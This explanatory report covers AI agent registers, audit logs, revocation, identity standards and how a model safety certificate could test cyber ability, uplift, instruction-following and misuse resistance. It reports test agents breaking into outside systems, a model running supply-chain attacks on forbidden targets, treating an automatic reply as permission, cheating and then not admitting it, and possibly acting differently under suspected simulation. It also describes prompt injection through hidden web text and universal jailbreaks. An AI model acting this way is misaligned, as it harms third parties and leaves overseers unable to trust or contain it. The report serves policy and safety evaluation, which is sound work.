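When the order arrives, the shop's software would look up the identifier, verify the signature, confirm that the entry is still valid and compare the order with the agent's permissions. Hadfield would make these checks a legal duty. Employers in the United States already face penalties if they don't check that a new employee may work there, and banks must check that a business opening an account is properly registered. If shops, banks and suppliers had a similar duty to check agents, an agent that lost its registration could no longer trade, and the state wouldn't need to find the software and switch it off.

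This is an attractive way to enforce a register because the parties doing the work already see every transaction. It also gives deployers a reason to register even if no inspector visits them.

Otsuka and colleagues say that nobody has established a baseline for the overhead of verification with large numbers of agents. They worry that it could grow with the square of the number of agents, since n agents that all deal with each other form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 pairs for a thousand agents. This worry applies better to large groups of agents that constantly call each other than to retail. The boot shop deals only with its own customers, so if it receives 2,000 orders a day from agents, it makes 2,000 checks.

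The check's mistakes may cost a shop more than the computing needed to run it. If the check wrongly rejects one valid order in 200, the shop loses ten of its 2,000 orders, or €450 at the price of the boots. The shop might sensibly skip the check for cheap goods that the customer pays for in advance. Otsuka and colleagues similarly suggest using strong credentials only where the risk is high.

A one-sided duty would also encourage shops to refuse too many orders. If the law punishes a shop for accepting an unregistered agent but not for turning away a registered one, a cautious shop will refuse anything unusual. The employment checks that Hadfield takes as a model had a similar effect. In 1990, the US General Accounting Office estimated that the law requiring them had led about one employer in twenty to start turning away applicants because of a foreign appearance or accent.

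A more basic problem with making shops refuse unregistered agents is that a shop can't check an agent's registration if it thinks it is dealing with a person. An agent that works through its owner's browser and pays with her card looks very much like her. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that, according to Amazon, didn't identify itself. Perplexity had argued that an AI assistant fetching content for a user works just like a human assistant. The duty would also give deployers of unregistered agents a stronger reason to disguise them. A register would therefore need a separate rule that agents must identify themselves, and a penalty for breaking it.

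### The log

The boots arrive in the wrong size, and the owner says she asked for 42. Whoever settles the dispute needs to know what she typed, what the agent read on the shop's page and what it ordered. M has records of the instruction and the agent's steps, and the shop has a record of the order. If another company's helper placed the order, that company has a third set of records.

A log is only useful if nobody can quietly edit it afterwards. A common technique is to chain the records together. Each record rᵢ gets a fingerprint

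hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is a function that turns data into a short code and hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the record before. If M changed the third record, every later fingerprint would stop matching. M could still recompute the whole chain, unless someone else had kept one of the old fingerprints. The shop's receipt could include the latest one, which would cost almost nothing and would fix the earlier records in place.

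The separate logs also have to be compatible. Otsuka and colleagues report that no standard ensures that different companies' records are consistent or even in the same format. They also criticise the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting agents to tools, because a tool call contains no reference to the consent that justified it. M's log might show that the agent pressed "buy" but not which of the owner's instructions led to it.

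### Revocation

To stop the agent, the owner can withdraw her permission, M can shut it down, or the registrar can cancel its entry. Of these, only cancellation depends on shops noticing it.

How quickly shops notice a cancellation depends on how long a credential lasts. Suppose a thief steals a working credential and places one order a minute. If shops accept credentials for a day without checking the register again, the thief can place 1,440 orders after the cancellation. If credentials last ten minutes, the thief can place ten. A protocol called CAEP shortens the delay further by notifying every subscribed shop as soon as the issuer withdraws a credential.

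The registrar will sometimes cancel a registration by mistake, perhaps because a rival filed false complaints or an official entered the wrong number. If this happened to the shopping agent, its owner would probably just have to buy the boots herself. A business could lose much more. The refund agent settles about 18,000 claims on a busy day, and customers' own agents would have to stop dealing with it if its registration were cancelled. If many customers used agents, a wrongful cancellation at noon could leave the shop's staff with thousands of claims to handle.

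Lawmakers would have to decide who pays when a registrar wrongly cancels an agent's registration. If the deployer bears the loss, the registrar has little reason to be careful, but if the registrar must compensate everyone it wrongly cuts off, it may wait too long in a real emergency. A reasonable compromise would be to suspend only the permission in question, such as paying refunds above €20, and to hold a hearing within a day or two. The insurance that Dyson suggests for harm to others could also cover wrongful cancellation. Registering each deployed agent also helps, because the registrar can cancel one entry without affecting M's other customers, which it couldn't do under Senator Warner's bill.

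Cancelling an agent's registration doesn't stop the software from sending emails, publishing text or looking for weaknesses in other computers, because none of these requires a counterparty's consent. Hadfield's off-switch only stops the agent from trading, so M's own stop button is still needed for everything else.

### The technical standards

Much of the American work on these problems happens at NIST, which launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to promote industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity. Any standards or protocols it produces will be voluntary, but Mondaq expects claimants' lawyers to cite them in negligence cases as evidence of what a careful company does.

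Twelve days earlier, NIST had opened consultation on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked how to identify agents, how to pass on authority and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's approval. It also asked how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what those will be. The paper concentrated on agents inside an organisation and left out "external agents from untrusted sources". The project would suit the employer's CV-screening agent well, but it left for later the case of a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent.

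The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST has since widened its scope. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles in October. They cover consumers as well as businesses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. It shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but it can't make a shop check anything.

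In April, Otsuka and colleagues had similarly found that no single standard covered an agent's whole life, from issuing its identity to recording its actions. They judged proof of identity to be the most mature part of the standards and delegation through several agents the least mature. A leading draft on agent authentication still had only the words "TODO Security" in place of a security analysis.

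Better engineering should fix many of these gaps, but it may never close the one between what an agent has permission to do and what its owner meant. A shop can't tell from a signed order for a €45 pair of boots whether the owner wanted them or a website tricked her agent into buying them.

### Where the link breaks

If the shop's refund agent and its stock-ordering agent share a credential, such as a key, the log shows the key but not which agent used it. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by Gravitee, a software company, in which 45.6 per cent of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9 per cent gave agents their own identities. Gravitee has a commercial interest, so these figures may be somewhat high or low, but the practice is common. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST's warning that sharing credentials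 will "resurrect vulnerabilities" that specialists have spent decades trying to remove.

A registered agent can also be misled. Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling shopping agents to send their purchases to a different address. The owner's agent obeys and has the boots sent to a thief. Its signature is genuine, its entry is current and €45 is within its limit, so the purchase passes every check. A low spending limit would protect the owner more than a better credential would. The register leads the shop to her, although she is a victim. This is still useful because she can ask M for the log, which may contain the page, but the register does not identify the person who wrote the hidden text.

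People who download a model and build their own agent have no provider to file an entry for them. Honest people could file one themselves, but others could have their agents pose as humans. Strict rules may also push some honest people out of the system. Otsuka and colleagues describe employees whose useful agents lack company credentials. When the company's systems block these agents, the employees move them to unapproved services that nobody logs. Hobbyists and small firms have the same difficulty, because a strict system tends to favour organisations that can afford an identity department over trustworthy ones.

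Foreign deployers are easier to identify than to hold liable. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only two come from companies incorporated in the EU, the German firms SAP and n8n. A European shop might learn that an American or Chinese company supplied an agent and that the agent's user lives in a third country, but it wouldn't sue abroad over €45. The register could require foreign deployers to appoint a local representative who must accept claims and has money to pay them. If shops then refused agents without a representative, deployers would have to appoint one to keep access to the market, even though a foreign court probably wouldn't force them to.

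The users of agents also lose some privacy. If every shop checks every order with the registrar, the registrar accumulates a record of where and when the owner shops. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that she holds a valid credential without revealing its contents, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that they don't hide the pattern of checks. Shops could instead download a list of cancelled entries every night. The registrar would then learn nothing about individual purchases, but a shop's list could be up to a day old. Investigators will always want records that connect one purchase with the next, which conflicts with the privacy requirement that nobody can connect them.

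### Agents inside a laboratory

Agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Investigators could therefore identify the agents from logs once they knew whose logs to read, but it took a week to find that out.

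A register of deployed agents would not have shortened that week. The agents had no customer and weren't supposed to reach the outside world, so nobody would have thought to register them. Even if OpenAI had registered them, the entry would have helped only if the agents had presented a credential while breaking in. Hadfield's duty to verify applies when two parties make a deal, and Hugging Face never agreed to deal with these agents.

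Another OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government didn't learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. A public register can help victims find out who was responsible for an incident only if they know it happened.

For cases like these, a duty to report would be more useful. In October, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten practices for handling agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that developers should watch for unexpected activity, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. The practices are voluntary, and Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that they leave victims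 dangerously exposed. New York's 72-hour rule will be binding from January, but developers will report to the state, not to the victims.

A register could still include laboratories, each listed with a contact who must answer within hours and the network addresses that its test machines use. Hugging Face could have compared those addresses with its own records. This would be cheap and would catch an agent that connected directly, but not one that had first gone through someone else's computer.

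### Trading algorithms and drones

Software has traded on stock markets on behalf of others for years. Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to identify the algorithm behind a trade when they report it. Each firm assigns its own identifiers and may not reuse them. One identifier covers a set of program code or a trading strategy, however many markets it trades in, so regulators evidently didn't try to count running copies.

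The same rules contain something close to Hadfield's duty to verify. A firm may not trade for a corporate client until the client has an official identifier. Many clients still lacked one shortly before the rule took effect, so the European regulator ESMA allowed six months of leniency. The threat of losing access to the market made companies register, but brokers who wanted their business helped them do it.

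Accurate records have been harder to obtain. In 2019, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined UBS £27.6 million for errors in 135.8 million transaction reports, and Goldman Sachs £34.3 million for errors in 220.2 million. The errors occurred over almost ten years, mostly before the algorithm codes existed. Both banks were licensed, closely supervised and easy to find. A register of millions of shopping agents would probably contain far more mistakes.

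The rules India's securities regulator issued in February 2025 for automated trading by private investors are closer to an agent register. Exchanges give each approved algorithm an identifier, and every automated order has to carry one. The broker is responsible for the orders and has to know which client sent them. An exchange can block a single identifier if its algorithm misbehaves. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they send more than ten orders a second, a threshold the exchanges set. These rules work partly because every order passes through a licensed broker and an exchange. Shopping agents have no such gateway, although card companies might be able to provide one.

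Drones are more like agents on the open internet, since anyone can buy one and fly it over a stranger. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) charges $5 for a registration that lasts three years. A hobbyist gets one number for all her drones, while a business has to register each one. Under a rule called Remote ID, most registered drones must also broadcast an identifier, their position and the operator's position. Passers-by can receive the signal, but only the FAA can connect it to a name, which it may give to the police. An agent register could similarly let shops see an agent's identifier but give the operator's name only to courts.

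The FAA postponed enforcement of Remote ID by six months, to March 2024, partly because the broadcasting equipment was hard to get. In June 2024, the US Government Accountability Office reported that local police forces knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was still building the system that would let them look up a drone's owner. In August 2024, it announced penalties of about $341,000 against 27 drone operators for various violations over almost two years, in a country with hundreds of thousands of registered drones. Registration was cheap and simple from the start, but it took much longer to give people who saw a suspicious drone a quick way to identify its owner.

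## What a safety certificate for a model could test

A model certificate would have to give some assurance before an agent causes a loss, whereas a register helps people afterward. The certificate's value would therefore depend on what the testers examined and what result they accepted. Government institutes and developers already test models for dangerous abilities, how much they help people who might do harm, whether they tend to exceed their instructions, and how well their safeguards resist misuse. A certificate could cover all of these, as well as how well the model's weights are protected against theft.

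### Which version to test

Testers could examine Company M's model right after pre-training, in the post-trained form that M releases, or inside a scaffold. Customers use the released model through M's service, where separate programs called classifiers scan inputs and outputs and block forbidden material.

Testing the pre-trained model would show what the weights contain before M teaches the model to refuse. This matters most if M plans to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away. Some developers try to keep dangerous capabilities out of the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this method effective on models that work with proteins, but said the effect might not last if someone fine-tunes the model afterwards. A test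 of the pre-trained model would miss the planning and tool use that reward-based training adds later.

Testing the released model shows how it behaves for ordinary customers. But a refusal to help with a cyberattack doesn't show that the model is unable to help. It may still have the ability, and anyone who got around the refusal or stole the weights could use it.

Testing the released model in a strong scaffold comes closest to showing what a capable agent provider could build with it, but the result depends on the scaffold and the token budget. In one set of cyber tasks, AISI uses a simple scaffold and stops the model after 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In its larger simulations, it allows 100 million tokens and still expects that more would help. A certificate should therefore state the scaffold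 and the token budget along with the score.

Some faults are in the product around the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that it first thought were useless to an attacker. When CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, about half of its attempts to take over the computer session the agent was using succeeded. Testing the same weights in another scaffold probably wouldn't have revealed those flaws.

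It is probably best to test the released weights twice in a strong scaffold, first with the classifiers off to measure what the model can do, then with them on to measure how well they prevent misuse. Most of the published results below come from models with the classifiers off, which are more dangerous than the versions on sale.

### Dangerous abilities

AISI tests cyber ability on "ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The testers give the model access to the network, tell it to attack and count the steps it completes.

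AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Ten attempts are few, so luck may explain part of the improvement on the first range. Both versions had the same name, so a certificate for "Mythos Preview" would not have shown which one had passed.

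A model could pass if it never finishes the range. Claude Opus 4.6 would have passed by that standard even though it got halfway on average, and a human criminal might be able to take over from there. A limit on the average number of steps completed would be stricter but somewhat arbitrary, since some steps matter more than others.

Even a clear result supports only a narrow claim. The Last Ones has no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

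AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this took five months and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. In December, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

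Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many reservations, including that Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody responding to the attack, and that it was smaller and simpler than most real networks. A fault in its setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

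At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, twelve runs would cost about $2,000. Most of the cost of such a test is in building the range, which can become too easy within months. A law that named a particular range in its pass mark would soon be out of date. It would be better for the law to name the ability, such as taking over a defended company network without human help, and let testers replace the range when it becomes too easy.

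The same model could pass one evaluator's test and fail another's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in four grades of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the three lower grades, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top grade. Astra would pass a test that required it to solve no top-grade challenges, but would fail one that required it never to take over Zero Energy.

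### Help given to people

A model that cannot do something dangerous itself may still help a person do it. AI safety researchers call this help "uplift", which means an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Measuring uplift requires comparing two groups of people, one with the model and one without.

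*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given eight weeks in a laboratory to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

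The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The models therefore gave no measurable advantage on the outcome that matters most for safety, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

Other measures suggest that the models did help a little. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to complete more steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

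Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about solving problems in the experts' own specialities. In the laboratory, participants struggled to get accurate answers from the models on one of the core tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A high score on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a novice using the model would succeed in the laboratory, though a low score is more reassuring because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be a good guide.

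The trial is weaker evidence about current models than about those of mid-2025. Some participants failed because the models gave them wrong answers, so a more accurate model might have changed the result. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biological tasks as novices with only the internet. They did those tasks on a computer, so the study doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, but it does make it risky to assume that the small effect of 2025 still holds.

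Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published it in February 2026. Few developers would keep a finished model off the market for eight months while a certifier ran a similar trial. Certifiers would probably have to rely on quicker tests for each model and use an occasional laboratory trial to find out how much those tests exaggerate.

The American developer Reflection used a quicker test for its model Beam. Novices wrote a plan for a hypothetical task related to biological weapons, and graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

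Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model from a Chinese developer, to find out how much risk Beam would add. This is reasonable for a developer, since withholding Beam would achieve little if an equally helpful model was already available. But the comparison would be a poor pass mark for a certificate, because if every new model may be slightly more helpful than the last, each one passes and the total risk keeps growing. If models are instead compared with people who have only the internet, the baseline stays the same as new models are released.

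### Acting outside instructions

A propensity test gives a model an ordinary assignment with limits and records whether it keeps to them, whereas in a capability test the model is told to attack. In September 2026, AISI published a propensity test of GPT-6 Astra. The model had a security task in a simulated environment, and the rest of the simulated internet was out of bounds.

AISI counted how often each model completed a "supply-chain attack" (tampering with software that other people build into their own) on an out-of-bounds target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The classifiers that should block such attacks were off, and no real systems were involved.

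It is not always obvious what counts as disobedience. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Likewise, if the refund agent asked the shop's staff to approve a €300 refund and got an out-of-office message, the shop would not want it to pay. After AISI tightened the instructions to allow work only on a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack, according to Help Net Security.

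In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, running them 122 times in total with access to the real internet. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks, but some of them took action against real people and organisations. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions, points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, and that AISI considers this a possible cause. A certificate should therefore quote the instructions the model received, since different wording might have produced a different rate of such actions.

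OpenAI reports the opposite result from its own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful unauthorised actions, such as making payments or deleting data, in realistic office and browsing tasks. Both findings may be correct, since Astra may behave better in an office and worse in a difficult security exercise, where exceeding the limits helps it to succeed. The office tasks are more relevant to the refund agent, while a firm that sells security-testing agents would care more about AISI's result. A certificate that a model "stays within its instructions" would therefore be too general.

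The rate also depends on what testers count. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs in AISI's cyber tests, and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. AISI defines cheating as doing something out of scope or expressly forbidden in order to achieve the goal. Sol's cheating rate is twice its rate in the supply-chain test because cheating includes much milder acts and the tasks were different. The models often failed to admit afterwards that they had cheated, so testers have to read the record of what a model did instead of asking it.

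AISI says the main limitation of its September test is that Astra may have noticed signs that the environment wasn't real and behaved differently as a result (simulation awareness). A certificate should at least record whether the testers checked the model's reasoning for evidence that it suspected a simulation.

### Resistance to misuse

If M's model has a dangerous ability, M will rely on refusals and classifiers to keep customers from using that ability. Testers check these safeguards by trying to defeat them. In particular, they look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets the model to answer almost any forbidden request. They can record how long a skilled team needs to find one.

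Safeguards have improved a great deal, measured by how long they take to break. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time the institute's team needed to get round them had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. But the team still found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, so none of those systems would have earned a certificate that required unbreakable safeguards.

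A realistic pass mark would specify how much effort a model must withstand. For example, it could require that two skilled teams with 40 hours each fail to find a universal jailbreak. The figure would need regular revision, because a failed human search is weaker evidence of safety once software can do the searching. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers can also easily repeat every jailbreak that worked on earlier versions, as OpenAI does with its own models.

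For ordinary agents, it matters more whether a stranger can use the model against its owner. In a "prompt injection", text on a web page or in an email gives the agent new instructions, like the hidden line that sent the boots to a thief. Testers can plant such text in a few hundred pages and count how often the model obeys. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. All three example agents read text from strangers, so this is probably the most useful test on the certificate for them.

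Some safeguards operate outside the model's weights. Classifiers run beside the model, and OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra more likely to refuse requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. A pass in this part of the certificate therefore applies only while the model runs on M's service with those protections on.

### Protection of the weights

Anyone who stole M's weights could run the model without classifiers and train away its refusals. The capability results with safeguards off therefore show how dangerous a stolen copy could be. If the danger is small, theft is mainly a commercial problem for M's developer, but if it is large, the certificate should require good security.

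An inspector has to check this by examining M's computers, its staff's access rights and its procedures, because testing the model can't establish it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, describes a possible scale of five security levels. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most determined operations by the most capable states. A certificate could require a higher level for a model with more dangerous abilities.

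For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the model's checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Measures like these may keep such cyber abilities from spreading for only a limited time. AISI estimates that models with published weights are four to six months behind the best ones in cyber ability, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra's abilities during 2027. A delay of a few months is still useful if defenders use it to repair their systems.

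A developer that publishes its model's weights can't pass this part of the certification, and its classifiers offer no protection once someone downloads the model. Such a model would have to be acceptable on its capability results alone.

### From a result to a pass or a fail

Someone has to decide which results are acceptable, which is difficult for capability tests because a high score isn't necessarily a defect. A model that finds weaknesses in a network can help the network's owner repair them. The leading developers therefore treat a dangerous ability as a reason for stronger safeguards rather than a failure.

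OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and then requires safeguards before release. It rates a model "Critical" if it could open up new routes, and then requires safeguards during development as well. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

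OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical after the model, among other things, found and exploited flaws in a web browser and a hardened operating system. It still released Astra in September 2026. OpenAI says its safeguards must prevent criminals from using the model for serious attacks and guard against unauthorised actions by the model itself.

Anthropic has similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do much greater damage. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic reached this conclusion by weighing several kinds of evidence, and an outsider couldn't reproduce it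 by adding up scores.

China's security standard for generative AI works more like a school examination. A government standards committee issued it in 2024, and it became a national standard in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including forbidden political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Three rules then decide the result:

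| Questions drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| At least 1,000 from the general bank | At least 90 per cent of answers acceptable |
| At least 300 that the model should refuse | The model refuses at least 95 per cent |
| At least 300 that it should answer | The model refuses no more than 5 per cent |

A certificate could usefully copy the third rule, because without it a developer could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything. Another advantage is that two assessors with the same questions should reach similar results, though they may disagree about which answers are acceptable. But a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, even if they all concern the same risk. That tolerance might be reasonable for rude remarks, but it would be far too high for working instructions for a weapon.

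The Chinese test and the company thresholds hardly overlap. GPT-6 Astra could in principle answer the test's questions acceptably and still take over a company's network, because the test contains no network to attack. A weak chatbot that expressed forbidden political opinions would fail the Chinese test but fall far below the companies' High and CB-1 thresholds. Neither checks whether a model is honest with customers, fair to job applicants or careful with money, so neither is a general certificate of safety.

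A propensity test needs a numerical limit, and the right one depends on how often people will use the model. If a model exceeds its instructions once in 1,000 tasks, a person who gives it five tasks a week might see this about once in four years. The shop's refund agent, which handles 18,000 claims on a busy day, would do it about 18 times that day. The authority could set a very low limit for all models, or accept a higher one if something outside the model, such as the payment system, restricts the damage. The second approach is more practical because even a very good model will sometimes make mistakes.

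### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for version 4.2 of Company M's model, the version named in the shopping agent's register entry. Its results and pass marks are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Company M's general-purpose model, version 4.2, with a digital fingerprint of its weights |
| Form tested | Released weights in the testers' own scaffold; classifiers on only for the misuse and hidden-instruction tests |
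| Cyber ability | Ten attempts at a 32-step network attack, 100 million tokens each. Finished none; average 9 steps. Limit: none finished and an average of 12. **Pass** |
| Help to novices | Written planning exercise, no laboratory work. People with the model included 5.2 of 14 necessary elements on average; people with only the internet, 4.8. Limit: a gain of 1. **Pass** |
| Keeping to instructions | 1,000 simulated office and shopping tasks, instructions attached. Exceeded them in 2. Limit: 5. **Pass** |
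| Hidden instructions | 500 web pages and emails with planted text. Obeyed 4. Limit: 5. **Pass** |
| Misuse | Two teams, 40 hours each. No universal jailbreak. **Pass** |
| Security of the weights | Inspection of M's premises and systems. Third of RAND's five levels; third required. **Pass** |
| Permitted conditions | Use through M's service with classifiers on. Agents that spend money need a limit that the model can't change. No publication of the weights. No use for security testing |
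| Expiry | Twelve months after issue, or as soon as M changes the weights |

The software firm could rely on this certificate for its refund agent as long as the shop's payment system enforced the €100 ceiling. If the ceiling were only written in the agent's instructions, the firm would break the certificate's conditions, because a customer might persuade the model to ignore it. M would have to enforce the shopping agent's €50 limit in the same way, across all the agent's copies.

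The employer would learn much less about its CV-screening agent. The planted emails give some idea of how the model would respond to instructions hidden in an applicant's CV, but none of the tests compares how it ranks equally qualified men and women, or equally qualified older and younger applicants. The employer would have to test that itself, using its own job descriptions.

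## How much a passed test proves

Suppose Company M's model did better than in the specimen certificate and followed its instructions in all 1,000 simulated tasks. It might still fail occasionally in use, because a model that rarely fails will often complete 1,000 tasks without a mistake. Statistical methods can set an upper limit on the failure rate, but only under assumptions that tend not to hold for agents.

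### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one task. If the tasks are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

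The approximation holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be 0.1 per cent. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it might fail 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials. Three million simulated refund claims at ten cents each would cost €300,000, which a large developer could afford. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest cyber range had a median cost of $168, and three million attempts at that price would cost about $500 million.

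A similar calculation works when testers do see failures. The bound is then the highest rate at which a result at least as good would still turn up 5 per cent of the time. For the specimen certificate, the bounds are:

| Result in the specimen certificate | Highest rate it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Exceeded instructions in 2 of 1,000 tasks | 0.63% of tasks |
| Obeyed 4 of 500 planted texts | 1.8% of texts |
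| Finished none of 10 network attacks | 26% of attempts |
| Neither of 2 teams found a universal jailbreak | 78% of such teams |

On a busy day of 18,000 claims, the refund agent might therefore exceed its instructions about 113 times, compared with 36 at the observed rate. The last two results are much weaker evidence. If the model could finish 26 per cent of its network attacks, a criminal who ran it ten times would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

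Repeated attempts at the test weaken the evidence further. The specimen certificate allows five failures in 1,000 tasks. A model with a true failure rate of eight in 1,000 would pass by luck about one time in five. If M submitted five slightly different versions, all with that failure rate, the chance of at least one passing would be about two in three. A certificate should therefore list every attempt, including the failed ones.

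All these figures assume independent trials drawn from the same mix of tasks as real use. Testers might write 50 scenarios and run each one 20 times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, those 1,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 50, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.3 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Failures in use also come in clusters, because a phrase that tricks one instance of the refund agent will probably work on the others. An average of 18 wrongful refunds a day could mean none for three months and then 1,600 in one day.

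Real tasks may be longer than test tasks. If a model goes wrong once in 1,000 actions, it has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a task of ten actions but an 18 per cent chance in a task of 200. Some users also look for weaknesses the testers missed, and a random sample of tasks can't represent what they try.

### When a low score reflects weak testing

A model passes a test of dangerous abilities when it fails to perform the dangerous task, so poor testing makes a pass easier. The model may have failed because testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or badly worded instructions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than the model version did.

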